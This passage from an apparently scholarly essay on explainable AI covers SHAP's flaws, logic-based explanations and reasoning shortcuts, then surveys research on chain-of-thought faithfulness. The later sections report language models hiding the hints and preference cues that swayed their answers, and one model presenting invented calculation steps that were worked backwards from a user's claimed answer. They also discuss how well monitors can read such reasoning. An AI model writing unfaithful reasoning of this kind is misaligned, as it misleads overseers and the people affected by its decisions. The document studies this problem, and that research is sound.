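Of the legal duties discussed earlier, the American credit notice is the closest match for a feature attribution, because it requires only the principal factors. An attribution can supply candidate factors, but the lender then has to check that they affected the decision, for instance by changing each one and running the model again. For accountability, the usefulness of a score depends on the record kept with it. If Cedar stores the model version, the method, the settings and the comparison group, another person can reproduce the result and ask who made those choices. For control, attributions can help people decide what to repair, but they don't give anyone the power to change or stop the system.

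A reason has to be general, but income's score of −0.375 does not carry over to a second applicant who earns the same 28,000 and has a recent default. Her expected output is 0.25 before either fact is known, and learning either one reduces it to 0. Whichever fact is learned first accounts for the whole reduction, so averaging over the two orders gives each a score of −0.125. Income therefore scores three times as much against the woman with the clean record, although both have the same income and face the same rule. If the second woman concluded that income was a minor problem, she might wait until her default was more than 24 months old, apply again, and be refused again. Both women can see from the rule that they need to earn 30,000.

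These failures partly support premise 2 of the dependence argument. A score cannot replace the reason a system acted on, and an applicant who treats it as one may take the wrong steps. To turn "income: −0.375" into a reason, Cedar would need a general statement, for example that its network refuses everyone who earns less than 30,000, whatever else is on the form. It would then have to show that this holds for every possible application, not just the few thousand the explainer tried. But the best results in this research came from running the model on the exact change somebody cared about, and an applicant can use such a result even if nobody ever finds a rule inside the network.

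## Applying logic to learned models

A proof about Cedar's network can cover every possible application, while rerunning the network tests only a sample of them. Researchers translate a trained model into a logical formula and pass it to an automated reasoner, a program that either finds an input with a given property or proves that none exists. If the reasoner proves that nobody with an income of 28,000 can get a loan, whatever else is on the form, the applicant's income was enough to guarantee her refusal.

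Other researchers use logic to make the decision itself. A network turns a raw input, such as a photograph, into symbols, and the system applies written rules to those symbols to reach a decision. People can read the rules, but the network has to learn when each symbol applies, and it may learn something quite different from what the symbol's name suggests.

### Guaranteeing a decision and changing it

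*Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) surveys work on proofs about trained models and defines the two main types of explanation used in that work. Let v be the applicant's form, κ(v) the model's decision on it, and S a set of inputs.

- S is an abductive explanation if every possible form x that agrees with v on the inputs in S gets the same decision: for all x, if x and v agree on S, then κ(x) = κ(v).
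- S is a contrastive explanation if a change to the inputs in S alone can alter the decision: for some x that agrees with v on everything outside S, κ(x) ≠ κ(v).

In both cases S must also be minimal, meaning that removing any input from it breaks the condition. Suppose a model has learned the loan rule and takes two inputs, income and credit record. The table compares the refused applicant with a woman who has the same income and a recent default.

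| Applicant | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Income 28,000, clean record | {income} | {income} |
| Income 28,000, recent default | {income} and {record} | {income, record} |

The clean record appears in none of the first applicant's explanations, although its SHAP score is +0.125. The second applicant has two abductive explanations because either problem is enough for a refusal. Her contrastive explanation contains both inputs, so unlike her SHAP scores, it shows that she has to fix both problems before she reapplies.

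Abductive and contrastive explanations are linked by a duality. Each abductive explanation is a minimal set of inputs that shares at least one input with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. If a set of fixed inputs shared no input with some contrastive explanation, all the inputs in that explanation would be free to change. Changing them could alter the decision, so the fixed inputs would not guarantee it. Programs use the duality to list all the explanations of a decision. An input counts as relevant if it appears in at least one explanation, and the relevant inputs are the same for both types.

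### Freeing one input at a time

The deletion algorithm that finds the axioms behind a conclusion in an ontology can also find an abductive explanation when it is applied to inputs instead of axioms. It fixes every input at the applicant's value and then frees them one at a time. After freeing each input, it uses the reasoner to search for a form that matches the remaining fixed inputs but gets a different decision. If such a form exists, the algorithm fixes that input again.

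For the refused applicant, the program might free the credit record first. The reasoner proves that the model refuses every applicant with an income of 28,000, so the record stays free. When the program also frees the income, the reasoner finds a form with an income of 30,000 and a clean record, which the model approves. The program therefore fixes the income again and returns {income} as the explanation. For the applicant with both problems, the explanation it finds would depend on the order in which it tries the inputs.

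The method can also improve explanations of models that people already consider readable. Suppose a decision tree checks for a recent default and then for income. The path to the applicant's refusal is "no recent default, income below 30,000", but the first condition is superfluous. Marques-Silva reports that paths in decision trees can contain any amount of such redundancy.

So far the guarantee covers only people who earn exactly 28,000. An "inflated" explanation widens each fixed value to all the values for which the guarantee still holds. For the loan rule, this turns "her income is 28,000" into "her income is below 30,000". If Cedar's network had learned that rule, the reasoner would recover the threshold even though nobody had written it down.

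This is the most serious challenge so far to premise 2 of the dependence argument, which requires the actual reason to exist in the system as an identifiable structure. The inflated explanation is general, covers the applicant's case, and is true of every possible form. The reasoner works from the whole function that the network computes, so two networks that always make the same decisions get the same explanations, even if their internal structures differ. A defender of premise 2 can object that the reasoner has found a rule that the network's behaviour always follows, but not what produces that behaviour. However, this difference could never affect an applicant as long as Cedar keeps the same network.

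### The charity that lends to people with two problems

If logic can determine which inputs are relevant, it can also check the scores that other methods give them. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) was the first in a series of papers that did this for SHAP. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, then proved that the scores can mislead for models with any number of inputs from four up. Their proof uses exact Shapley values, so estimating the values more accurately would not fix the problem.

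One of their examples is a function of four yes-or-no inputs, which could represent a hypothetical charity's lending rule. The charity lends to residents of its city who have exactly two of three problems: rent arrears, unpaid bills and card debt. It thinks people with fewer problems can manage, and it sends people with all three to a debt adviser.

| Number of problems | Combinations | Resident | Not a resident |
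|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | No loan | No loan |
| One | 3 | No loan | No loan |
| Two | 3 | Loan | No loan |
| Three | 1 | No loan | No loan |

A resident with all three problems applies, and the charity turns her down. The only abductive explanation for the refusal is the three problems together. They rule out a loan wherever she lives, so her place of residence is irrelevant. Each problem alone is a contrastive explanation, because solving it would get her the loan.

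We compute the Shapley values by treating all 16 combinations of the four inputs as equally likely. Her residence comes first, second, third and last equally often in SHAP's orderings of the inputs.

| Already known | Expected output before her residence | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3/16 | 3/8 | +3/16 |
| One problem | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| Two problems | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| All three problems | 0 | 0 | 0 |

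The only irrelevant input has the largest score, 11/64 or about +0.17, which is the average of the four changes. All the scores must add up to −3/16, the difference between her outcome and the average outcome, so each of the three problems gets about −0.12.

The opposite error also occurs. Another of Huang and Marques-Silva's functions uses one input as a switch to select which of two other inputs it returns. When those two are both 1, the switch gets a score of zero, although the switch and the selected input together guarantee the output.

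To find out how common such errors are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 functions of four yes-or-no inputs that do not always give the same output (*Explainability is NOT a Game*, 2023). They mainly reported the share of functions with at least one error. Each function has 16 possible input combinations, and their counts also give the share of all 1,048,544 cases that contain an error.

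| Error | Functions with at least one such case | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant input gets a score other than zero | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant input outscores a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| A relevant input gets zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant input gets the highest score | 1.90% | 0.16% |

The charity's mistake is therefore rare, at about one case in 630, but an irrelevant input scores higher than a relevant one in a tenth of cases. Neither figure applies to lending, because the survey gives equal weight to every function, including many that no lender would want. The proofs for larger models show that bad cases exist but not how often training produces them, which Huang and Marques-Silva leave as an open question. They also disclose that NeurIPS rejected their paper, and recommend that people read the reviews.

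### Was the score ever meant to show relevance?

One reply is that the two methods serve different purposes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, distinguishes sets of inputs that are sufficient to preserve or change an output from scores that measure each input's contribution. Living in the city improves an average applicant's chances with the charity from 3/16 to 3/8. The score of +0.17 correctly describes how much learning that fact changes the expected outcome, averaged over the possible orders of learning the facts, but it doesn't show what would have changed the decision.

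The critics answer that advocates of Shapley values did make that claim. Huang and Marques-Silva quote an early paper on the method, which states that an input with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. The theorem behind the method supports only the weaker claim that an input gets zero if it never changes anyone's outcome. In 2020, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* had already warned that the game behind the scores does not match the uses people propose for them.

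The reply seems right about the mathematics, but it doesn't help a lender that has to name the factors behind a refusal. In the charity's case, the lender could truthfully say "Compared with our average applicant, your address counted in your favour", but not "your address was the main factor". A lender could list only the scores that count against the applicant, which would have left the address out here. This isn't reliable either, because in 1.1% of Marques-Silva and Huang's cases an irrelevant input outscored a relevant one with the same sign.

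The critics still use Shapley values. *The Explanation Game* (2025) proposes a new definition of SHAP scores meant to avoid the flaws, and a practical way to estimate them. Marques-Silva also describes several proposals that derive scores from abductive explanations. A simple version would set the payoff at 1 if the known inputs guarantee the decision and 0 if they don't. In the charity example, each of the three problems would then score 1/3 and residence would score 0. For the refused loan applicant, income would score 1 and the clean record 0.

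### From trees to neural networks

How hard it is to compute one explanation depends on the type of model. The table summarises Marques-Silva's account.

| Model | In theory | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers, and models whose output never falls when an input rises | Fast algorithms exist | Easy |
| Decision lists, random forests and boosted trees | Computationally hard in the worst case | Reasoners can explain them efficiently |
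| Neural networks | Computationally hard in the worst case | Medium-sized and large networks have been a challenge since 2019 |

As of 2024, collections of trees were roughly the most complex models that people could routinely explain with a guarantee that holds for every input. Networks are harder partly because each unit in a common design is either on or off. With 300 such units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, and although a reasoner can exclude many at once, it may not exclude enough to finish. Cedar's network, with its several million numbers, is probably too large to explain this way. A lender that wants provable explanations could use boosted trees instead, and would lose little if they predict repayment equally well.

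Researchers mainly handle larger networks by narrowing the guarantee. A distance-restricted explanation covers only forms within a certain distance of the applicant's, so researchers can use existing tools that check whether small changes to an input can alter a network's output. Marques-Silva reports that this has greatly increased the size of the networks they can explain. But suppose the distance allows income to change by at most 1,000. Every form in that range is refused, so no input needs to be fixed and the explanation is empty. LIME had the same problem with a small neighbourhood, although here the applicant at least gets a proof about that range.

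Explanations can also be too long. If a model weighs forty inputs and thirty must stay fixed to guarantee a refusal, few applicants will find the list useful. Researchers have therefore developed probabilistic explanations, which are shorter because the conditions they list only have to lead to the same decision in most cases, such as 95%, rather than in all of them.

Some of the length comes from forms that nobody would ever submit. A guarantee over every possible form has to hold even for a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job, and the reasoner may have to fix an extra input to exclude that case. One proposed solution is to infer which combinations of inputs are realistic and guarantee the result only for those. Somebody then has to check the inferred limits, because an unusual but real applicant might fall outside them.

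The explanations are also written in terms of the model's inputs, which works for inputs such as income and defaults but not for images. If a network reads a photograph of a payslip, an abductive explanation is a set of pixels whose values guarantee the refusal. Even if the proof is correct, a list of pixels does not give anyone a reason they can contest.

### Putting the rules after the network

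A concept bottleneck model avoids explanations made of pixels by basing its decisions on concepts that people use. A network first predicts these named concepts, and a second stage makes the decision from those predictions alone. In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues built such models for tasks including grading arthritis in knee X-rays, with concepts such as bone spurs. If the model gets a concept wrong, a doctor can correct it and see whether the grade changes. The second stage is usually learned too, so its weights may still need explaining.

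Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit logic. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, concentrate on those in which a network extracts the concepts and written rules connect them to the decision. In their running example, a car has to stop if its camera shows a pedestrian or a red light. Given an image, the network might put the probability of a red light at 0.9 and that of a pedestrian at 0.2. A probabilistic system then adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of concepts that lead to each decision:

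P(decision | image) = Σ P(concepts | image), summed over the combinations for which the rules yield that decision

The car goes only if there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian. If the two are independent, the probability of this is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of stopping is 0.92.

Despite the name, the rules do not always take part in the decision. Marconato and colleagues compare four designs:

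| Design | How training uses the rules | Role of the rules in a decision | Can a decision break the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic predictors, such as DeepProbLog | To compute the probability of the known outcome | They determine the outcome | No |
| Abductive Learning | To work back from the known outcome to concepts that fit it | They determine the outcome | No |
| Logic Tensor Networks | To measure, by degrees, how well the concepts fit the known outcome | They help select the outcome | Sometimes |
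| Semantic Loss | To penalise concepts and outcomes that conflict | None | Yes |

A lender that used Semantic Loss could truthfully say that it had trained its network on its lending policy, but the network would not use the policy when refusing a loan. XPLAIN's causal model likewise shaped the program but was not used when the program ran. However, XPLAIN derived each step of its program from the model, whereas the penalty in Semantic Loss only makes violations of the policy less likely.

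### Right decisions from the wrong symbols

Collecting labels for every concept is expensive, so developers usually train these systems on outcomes alone. Suppose a fourth lender, Dogwood, uses a network that takes scanned payslips and credit reports and outputs two symbols, "low income" and "recent default". A written rule then refuses the loan if either is true. Dogwood trains the network on old files marked only "granted" or "refused".

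The network could learn to swap the two symbols, reporting "recent default" when the payslip shows a low income and "low income" when the credit report shows a default. Every decision would still be correct, because the rule treats the symbols alike. But the applicant who earns 28,000 and has never defaulted would get a letter about a default, and she might spend weeks disputing it with the credit bureau.

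Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, in which a system makes accurate predictions that comply with the rules but attaches the wrong meaning to its concepts. Dogwood's applicants have neither problem, only a low income, only a default, or both. To get every decision right, the network must report no problem for people who have none and at least one problem for everyone else. For each of the three refused groups, it can report only a low income, only a default, or both. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of using the symbols that get every decision right, only one of which reports every group's problems correctly.

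If the four groups are equally common and the network has swapped the symbols, Dogwood will decide every application correctly but give two-thirds of the people it refuses the wrong reason. A network that had learned the right meanings would have the same accuracy. More data of the same sort would not help, because the swap fits every file that Dogwood could add.

In other tasks more data does help. Marconato and colleagues describe a system that learns to read handwritten digits when told only the sum of each pair. Suppose the training set contains just two examples, 4 and 5 with the sum 9, and 3 and 2 with the sum 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right. If two different digits may get the same value, 60 readings fit both sums. Adding a pair of 2s with the sum 4 settles the meaning of 2, and therefore of 3. Adding 2 and 4 with the sum 6 then settles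 4, and therefore 5.

A shortcut causes harm when somebody reuses the symbols. If the car's network reports pedestrians as red lights, the car still stops for both. But its owner may later add a rule that lets the car keep going in an emergency as long as there are no pedestrians. If there are people in front of the car in an emergency, the network reports a red light and no pedestrians, so the car drives towards them. Dogwood would have the same problem if it chose to ignore defaults. It would start lending to people with low incomes and keep refusing people with defaults.

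### Remedies in 2025 and 2026

The most direct remedy is for a person to label the concepts in some of the training files. Labeling a few files "low income, no default" gives the network evidence against the swap. Marconato and colleagues review nine other strategies, and two of them are easy to try on Dogwood's 27 possibilities.

One approach is to train the network on a second task that uses the same concepts. Suppose Dogwood also offers a card to anyone without a recent default, whatever they earn. The network now has to get "recent default" right for everybody, and only 4 of the 27 possibilities remain. Under all four, the network gives the correct reason to people whose only problem is a low income. The four differ for people with a recent default, whose income the network may still misreport.

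The other is to restrict what each symbol can depend on. Dogwood could use one network that sees only the payslip and another that sees only the credit report. If the training files include all four groups, and each network responds only to whether its document shows a problem, the correct reading is the only one that gets every decision right. This works because income and defaults come in separate documents, whereas a car's camera captures pedestrians in the same image as everything else.

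*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) tries to reduce labelling effort by using prototypes, a small number of labelled examples that anchor each concept. The paper reports very good results on difficult tasks from RSBench, a set of tests designed to expose shortcuts. Its theoretical result assumes that examples of the same concept form clusters in the network's internal representation. Marconato and colleagues include prototypes in their review but still consider finding effective remedies that don't require much labelling an open problem.

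Researchers disagree somewhat about how much a system's design affects reasoning shortcuts. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, encode the rules and constraints together in a single matrix and conclude that the way a system couples rules to a network is critical for reducing shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues maintain that changing the neuro-symbolic architecture cannot by itself prevent them. Both can be right, because a better coupling may steer training towards the correct meanings more often but can't make Dogwood's rule distinguish two symbols that the rule treats alike.

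It would therefore be useful to know before training whether a set of rules permits shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) studies this question and how much computation it takes to answer. The paper also discusses earlier work on concept bottleneck models that learn both concepts and rules. Such a model can get both wrong in ways that cancel out, for instance by labelling high incomes "low" and learning to lend to people with "low" incomes.

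When a developer can't remove a shortcut, the system can at least indicate its uncertainty. BEARS, a 2024 method, does this by training several networks and comparing the concepts they predict. If half of Dogwood's networks attribute a refusal to income and half to a default, a person should read the file before anyone writes the letter. Many systems cannot represent this uncertainty properly because they treat the concepts as independent. If such a system gives each problem a probability of 0.5, it gives a probability of 0.25 to the applicant having neither, and so to granting her the loan. Training on her refusal penalises that 0.25, which pushes the network towards a high probability for one problem, possibly the wrong one.

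### What the rules can still guarantee

In designs where the rules determine the outcome, Dogwood can guarantee that it refuses everyone for whom the network's output indicates a problem, but it cannot infer from the rules that the applicant has that problem. The same limit applies to proofs about the system. A reasoner could show that "recent default" alone guarantees a refusal, or that a car always stops when "pedestrian" is true. Both results would be correct, but they would be about the symbols, which may track something other than actual defaults or pedestrians.

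Dogwood's symbols also appear to satisfy both of Smith's conditions for a knowledge representation. Anyone would naturally take "recent default" to state that the applicant has defaulted, and the symbol causes the refusal. A system can therefore meet both conditions and still give a false reason. Alder has a milder form of this problem. A clerk may type the wrong income, but that mistake affects one applicant, who can spot it on her form. Dogwood's network could make the same mistake about everyone who has only one of the two problems.

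Explicit symbols do give Dogwood something specific to check. An employee could read 200 files, note which applicants actually have low incomes or defaults, and compare her notes with the network's symbols, which is much less work than labelling the training set. She could also replace the payslip in one file with a better one and see which symbol changes. Cedar's network has no named intermediate symbols to compare with the documents, so the same test would show her only whether the decision changed.

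## Reasons stated by language models or read from their internals

Unlike Cedar's network, a language model can give its reasons in ordinary English. Suppose a fifth lender, Elm, puts its loan policy and the applicant's form into a prompt and asks a language model to decide. Before it answers, the model writes: "The policy requires an income of at least 30,000. She earns 28,000, so she does not qualify." This text is called a chain of thought. It cites a general rule and the fact that makes the rule apply to the applicant, as premise 1 of the dependence argument requires. Elm did not have to build an ontology to get this text.

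A chain of thought is also more likely than a LIME score to be the actual reason, because it comes before the decision. Most language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each from the prompt and everything written so far. The sentence about 30,000 is therefore an input to the word "refuse". But the form is also an input, and the applicant's postcode on it can affect the answer whatever the chain of thought contains.

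*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) divides faithfulness into measurable properties. Roughly, a chain of thought is sufficient if it determines the answer by itself, complete if the prompt affects the answer only through it, and necessary if the answer depends on it. To test the last two, researchers block the network's access to the prompt or to the chain of thought and compare the answers. Elm's chain of thought would be incomplete if the postcode affected the answer directly.

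Elm's text could pass all of these tests and still omit something important. Suppose the applicant also receives housing benefit, and the model leaves it out of her income because of her postcode. The sentence "She earns 28,000" then determines the refusal but doesn't explain why the model used that figure.

### Planting a hint

Researchers rarely know what caused a model's answer, so they plant a cause and look for it in the text:

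1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 difficult reasoning tasks. In one version, the right answer to every example question in the prompt was (A). Such cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points, and the models' explanations systematically left them out.

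Those models wrote out their steps because the prompt asked them to. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which routinely write a long chain of thought before answering. In 2025 Anthropic tested two of them with six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

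Young then gave similar hints, all pointing to wrong answers, to 12 models, newer and older, with publicly available weights. Five types of hint changed 10,276 answers. Two methods of judging the models' text gave different results. The first counted any mention of the hint and passed the remaining cases to a panel of language models. The second used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

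| Hint | Cases | Acknowledged, first method | Acknowledged, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data contain this answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Somebody took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
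| All five | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The professor row shows how much the definition of faithfulness matters. A chain of thought may mention the professor and then present what looks like an independent argument for the professor's answer. Whether that is faithful depends on whether the reader wants to know what information the model received or what influenced its answer, and Elm's applicant needs to know the latter.

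The rate measured by the stricter method ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, far above its 39% in the Anthropic study. But Young's hints were more explicit and the two studies used different criteria, so the higher score doesn't show that models have improved.

A model may also answer the same question differently each time, so a switched answer is weaker evidence of a hint's influence than it looks. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, gave models hints towards the right answer, then retried the questions where the answer had switched, this time without a hint. The models got about three-quarters of these questions right at least once in two attempts. Young used settings that minimise random variation, which should reduce this problem.

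A chain of thought that omits a hint, and so leaves out part of the explanation, may still help to produce the answer. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found in 2025 that hints a model never mentions can still affect its answer through its chain of thought, much as the postcode did in the housing benefit example.

Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer, the part an ordinary user reads. A rough keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this to mean that the models suppress what they have recognised. The final answers may instead have omitted the hint because the question asked only for a choice between four options. In either case, if Elm writes its refusal letters from final answers, the letters may leave out influences that its own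 records contain.

### Preferences in an email

In a loan file, the influence on a model might be an email in which a branch manager complains about lending to bakery workers, which is not much like a professor's opinion attached to an exam question. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to the loan file. The study gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, together with signs of somebody's preference. The preference was either in the user's message or in material that a software tool returned, and it was either summarized plainly or left for the model to infer from raw emails, notes or browsing history.

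For the answers that followed the preference, they counted how many chains of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer to it; merely mentioning the preference did not count. All 15 models stated such a decision less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer it. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. When a second language model judged the same texts, the absolute rates differed but the main findings held.

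The result does not prove that the preference caused each answer, because some models might have taken the same side without it. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by using only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue. The pattern is a problem for a lender because Elm's model gets most of its information about an applicant from documents, where the tested models were least likely to disclose an influence.

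### Tests that fail their own test

Hints work only when the researcher knows what to plant. To assess an ordinary chain of thought, researchers have proposed automatic scores. One common score deletes each step in turn and measures how far the probability of the answer moves:

score = (1/T) × Σ |P(answer | whole text) − P(answer | text without step i)|

T is the number of steps. A high score means that the answer depends on the text, which is supposed to indicate faithfulness.

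Angdembay and colleagues compared such scores with human judgements of individual chains of thought. The table shows the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen unfaithful text as more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting steps | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Asking a language model to judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

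The deletion score did worse than chance. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has actually solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, whereas an explanation constructed to fit a fixed answer no longer supports that answer. Elm's refusal illustrates the first case. If somebody deletes "She earns 28,000", the model can reread the figure on the form and still refuse. The deleted sentence would then be scored as irrelevant, although it states the right reason.

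Using only whether an answer was wrong to identify the texts that people had marked unfaithful scored 0.696, better than any of the automatic scores, because 69% of those texts led to wrong answers. The people marking the texts could probably see whether the answer was right, which may partly explain this result. The study used one set of human labels and fairly old models. However, it also notes that Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in May 2026 that similar scores did worse than chance on cases constructed so that the researchers knew the truth.

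*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that even this "ground truth" depends on how researchers design the task, since nobody can observe faithfulness directly. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt, so a single run is weak evidence. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), however, reports that its scores responded as expected when researchers gave models undisclosed help with mathematics and other multi-step questions. A score can therefore detect hidden influences that researchers plant, but the ones that affect Elm's applicants may be of a different kind.

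### When a monitor reads the text

Elm may not need a perfectly faithful text if it only wants to catch bad decisions. A monitor, either a person or another model, could read each chain of thought and flag any that mentions a postcode. The text is useful if the monitor catches more bad decisions with it than without. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that evidence that a text is faithful doesn't show that it is useful to a monitor, or vice versa.

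In the first case study, a model analysed computer code for security flaws. Three language models were then given the code, the chain of thought and the reference answer, and judged whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. They chose the right label 42% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have been right 53% of the time. Across the three models, they marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect, and they all accepted one coherent account whose central claim was technically false. Two people given the same material agreed with each other moderately well. The judges' poor performance is weak evidence about whether the texts were faithful to the model's reasoning, because a perfectly faithful account of bad reasoning would have been just as hard for them to assess.

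The second study used the professor hint. A monitor correctly classified all 22 cases by whether the hint had changed the answer. But a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the chain of thought contributed nothing measurable. Monitoring can therefore succeed without showing whether the stated reasoning is true.

### The case for believing the text

Hint experiments mostly use questions that a model could answer without writing anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that on harder tasks, by contrast, the model needs the text to compute the answer. A network can perform only a limited number of successive operations for each token. If a calculation needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text must contain at least some of the work. Model designs that do more reasoning internally would weaken this argument.

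The argument gives Elm little reassurance, because comparing 28,000 with 30,000 is easy. It would better fit an application that required the model to reconcile three years of a small bakery's accounts.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer broader evidence. They reason that a faithful explanation should help somebody predict what the model will do in similar cases. If Elm's model refuses an applicant "because her income is below 30,000", a reader should expect it to approve the same person at 31,000. They asked 18 models to decide and explain cases from data on health, business and ethics, including whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five other language models then predicted each model's decision on a case that differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of possible improvement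 that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, for example, the gain is 20%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%, and results were similar when the predictors read the chain of thought instead. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from a different model that had given the same answer, even a stronger one. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

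A stated reason should be general, and prediction tests whether it is. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. If a refusal letter gave an equally empty reason, the applicant could detect this only by comparing her case with somebody else's.

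A reason can correctly predict a model's decisions without being their cause. If applicants from poorer postcodes usually have lower incomes, "low income" may predict the decisions of a model that relies on postcodes. To find out which one the model uses, Elm has to change the income alone and run the model again.

### What developers disclose

A lender that buys access to a model may not see the original chain of thought. Li and colleagues distinguish between the raw text, the summary that the provider releases instead, and the explanation that a user reads. A summary may leave out doubts and reversals, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Elm could therefore be sending its applicants an edited version of a text whose faithfulness was already uncertain.

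Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, examined what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026 about how well their models' chains of thought can be monitored. They looked for five things: outside access to the raw chain of thought and details of the model's design, the text's readability, its faithfulness, the share of harmful behaviour that a monitor misses, and how much the text helps a monitor that can already see the model's actions. All three companies fully reported the last of these and partly reported the other four.

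Anthropic and OpenAI report evaluations of faithfulness that use different methods, while Google DeepMind does not report such evaluations systematically in its safety reports. No company publishes a full set of tests, and outsiders can rarely repeat those that are published. All three companies have also reported signs that the reasoning of some of their newest models is harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

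Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified outsiders, such as evaluators who work inside the companies, access to the raw text. This would help hold developers accountable for their claims. A refused applicant still could not learn from it whether the reasoning in her own case was faithful, because the proposed measurements are averages over many tasks.

### Changing what the network represents

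If a language model's stated reasons are unreliable, researchers can look inside the network instead. The model's internal state at each token is a long list of numbers, and they try to find patterns in it that correspond to ideas. They then change a pattern and see whether the output changes as they would expect if the pattern represented the idea.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a clear example in 2025. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found activity inside the network that corresponded to "Texas", although the model did not write the word. When they replaced this activity with activity for "California", the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This showed that the original activity had the meaning the researchers had given it and helped produce the answer.

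The same work found a case in which the model's internals contradicted its written reasoning. A user asked for the result of a calculation involving a cosine that the model could not easily work out, and claimed to have got 4. The model wrote down a value for the cosine that led to 4, as if it had calculated it. The researchers traced that value back to the user's answer, so the model had worked backwards from it.

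Many results are less clear. In the security study, Li and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, to detect whether its reasoning contained a particular step, such as identifying a flaw. The probes did well, but so did classifiers given only the text, so the probes might merely have detected what the network had just processed. The researchers then fixed the activity pattern that one probe used at its average value, which changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases. Doing the same to random patterns changed between 5 and 11 verdicts. The probe's pattern probably had some influence, but most verdicts stayed the same without it.

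For the professor hint, the researchers tried seven ways of finding a compact part of the network that controlled the effect, and none worked reliably. The influence may be spread across the network, or the methods may be too weak to find such a part. The researchers still knew that the professor's opinion had changed the answers, because they had added it themselves and compared the results. The failed searches therefore don't show that such a system has no identifiable reason to report, as a defender of premise 2 might conclude.

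### A language model with named concepts

Some developers design models from the start to have internals that are easier to read. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs. It extends the concept bottleneck, which bases a decision on named concepts, to text generation. An ordinary network does most of the processing, and a layer of concepts sits between it and the choice of each token. Some information doesn't fit any named concept, so the model also includes unnamed concepts and a remainder for what the concepts don't capture.

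The layer simply adds up contributions, which makes it possible to divide the score of every candidate word exactly:

score of a word = Σ (contribution of each named concept) + contribution of everything unnamed

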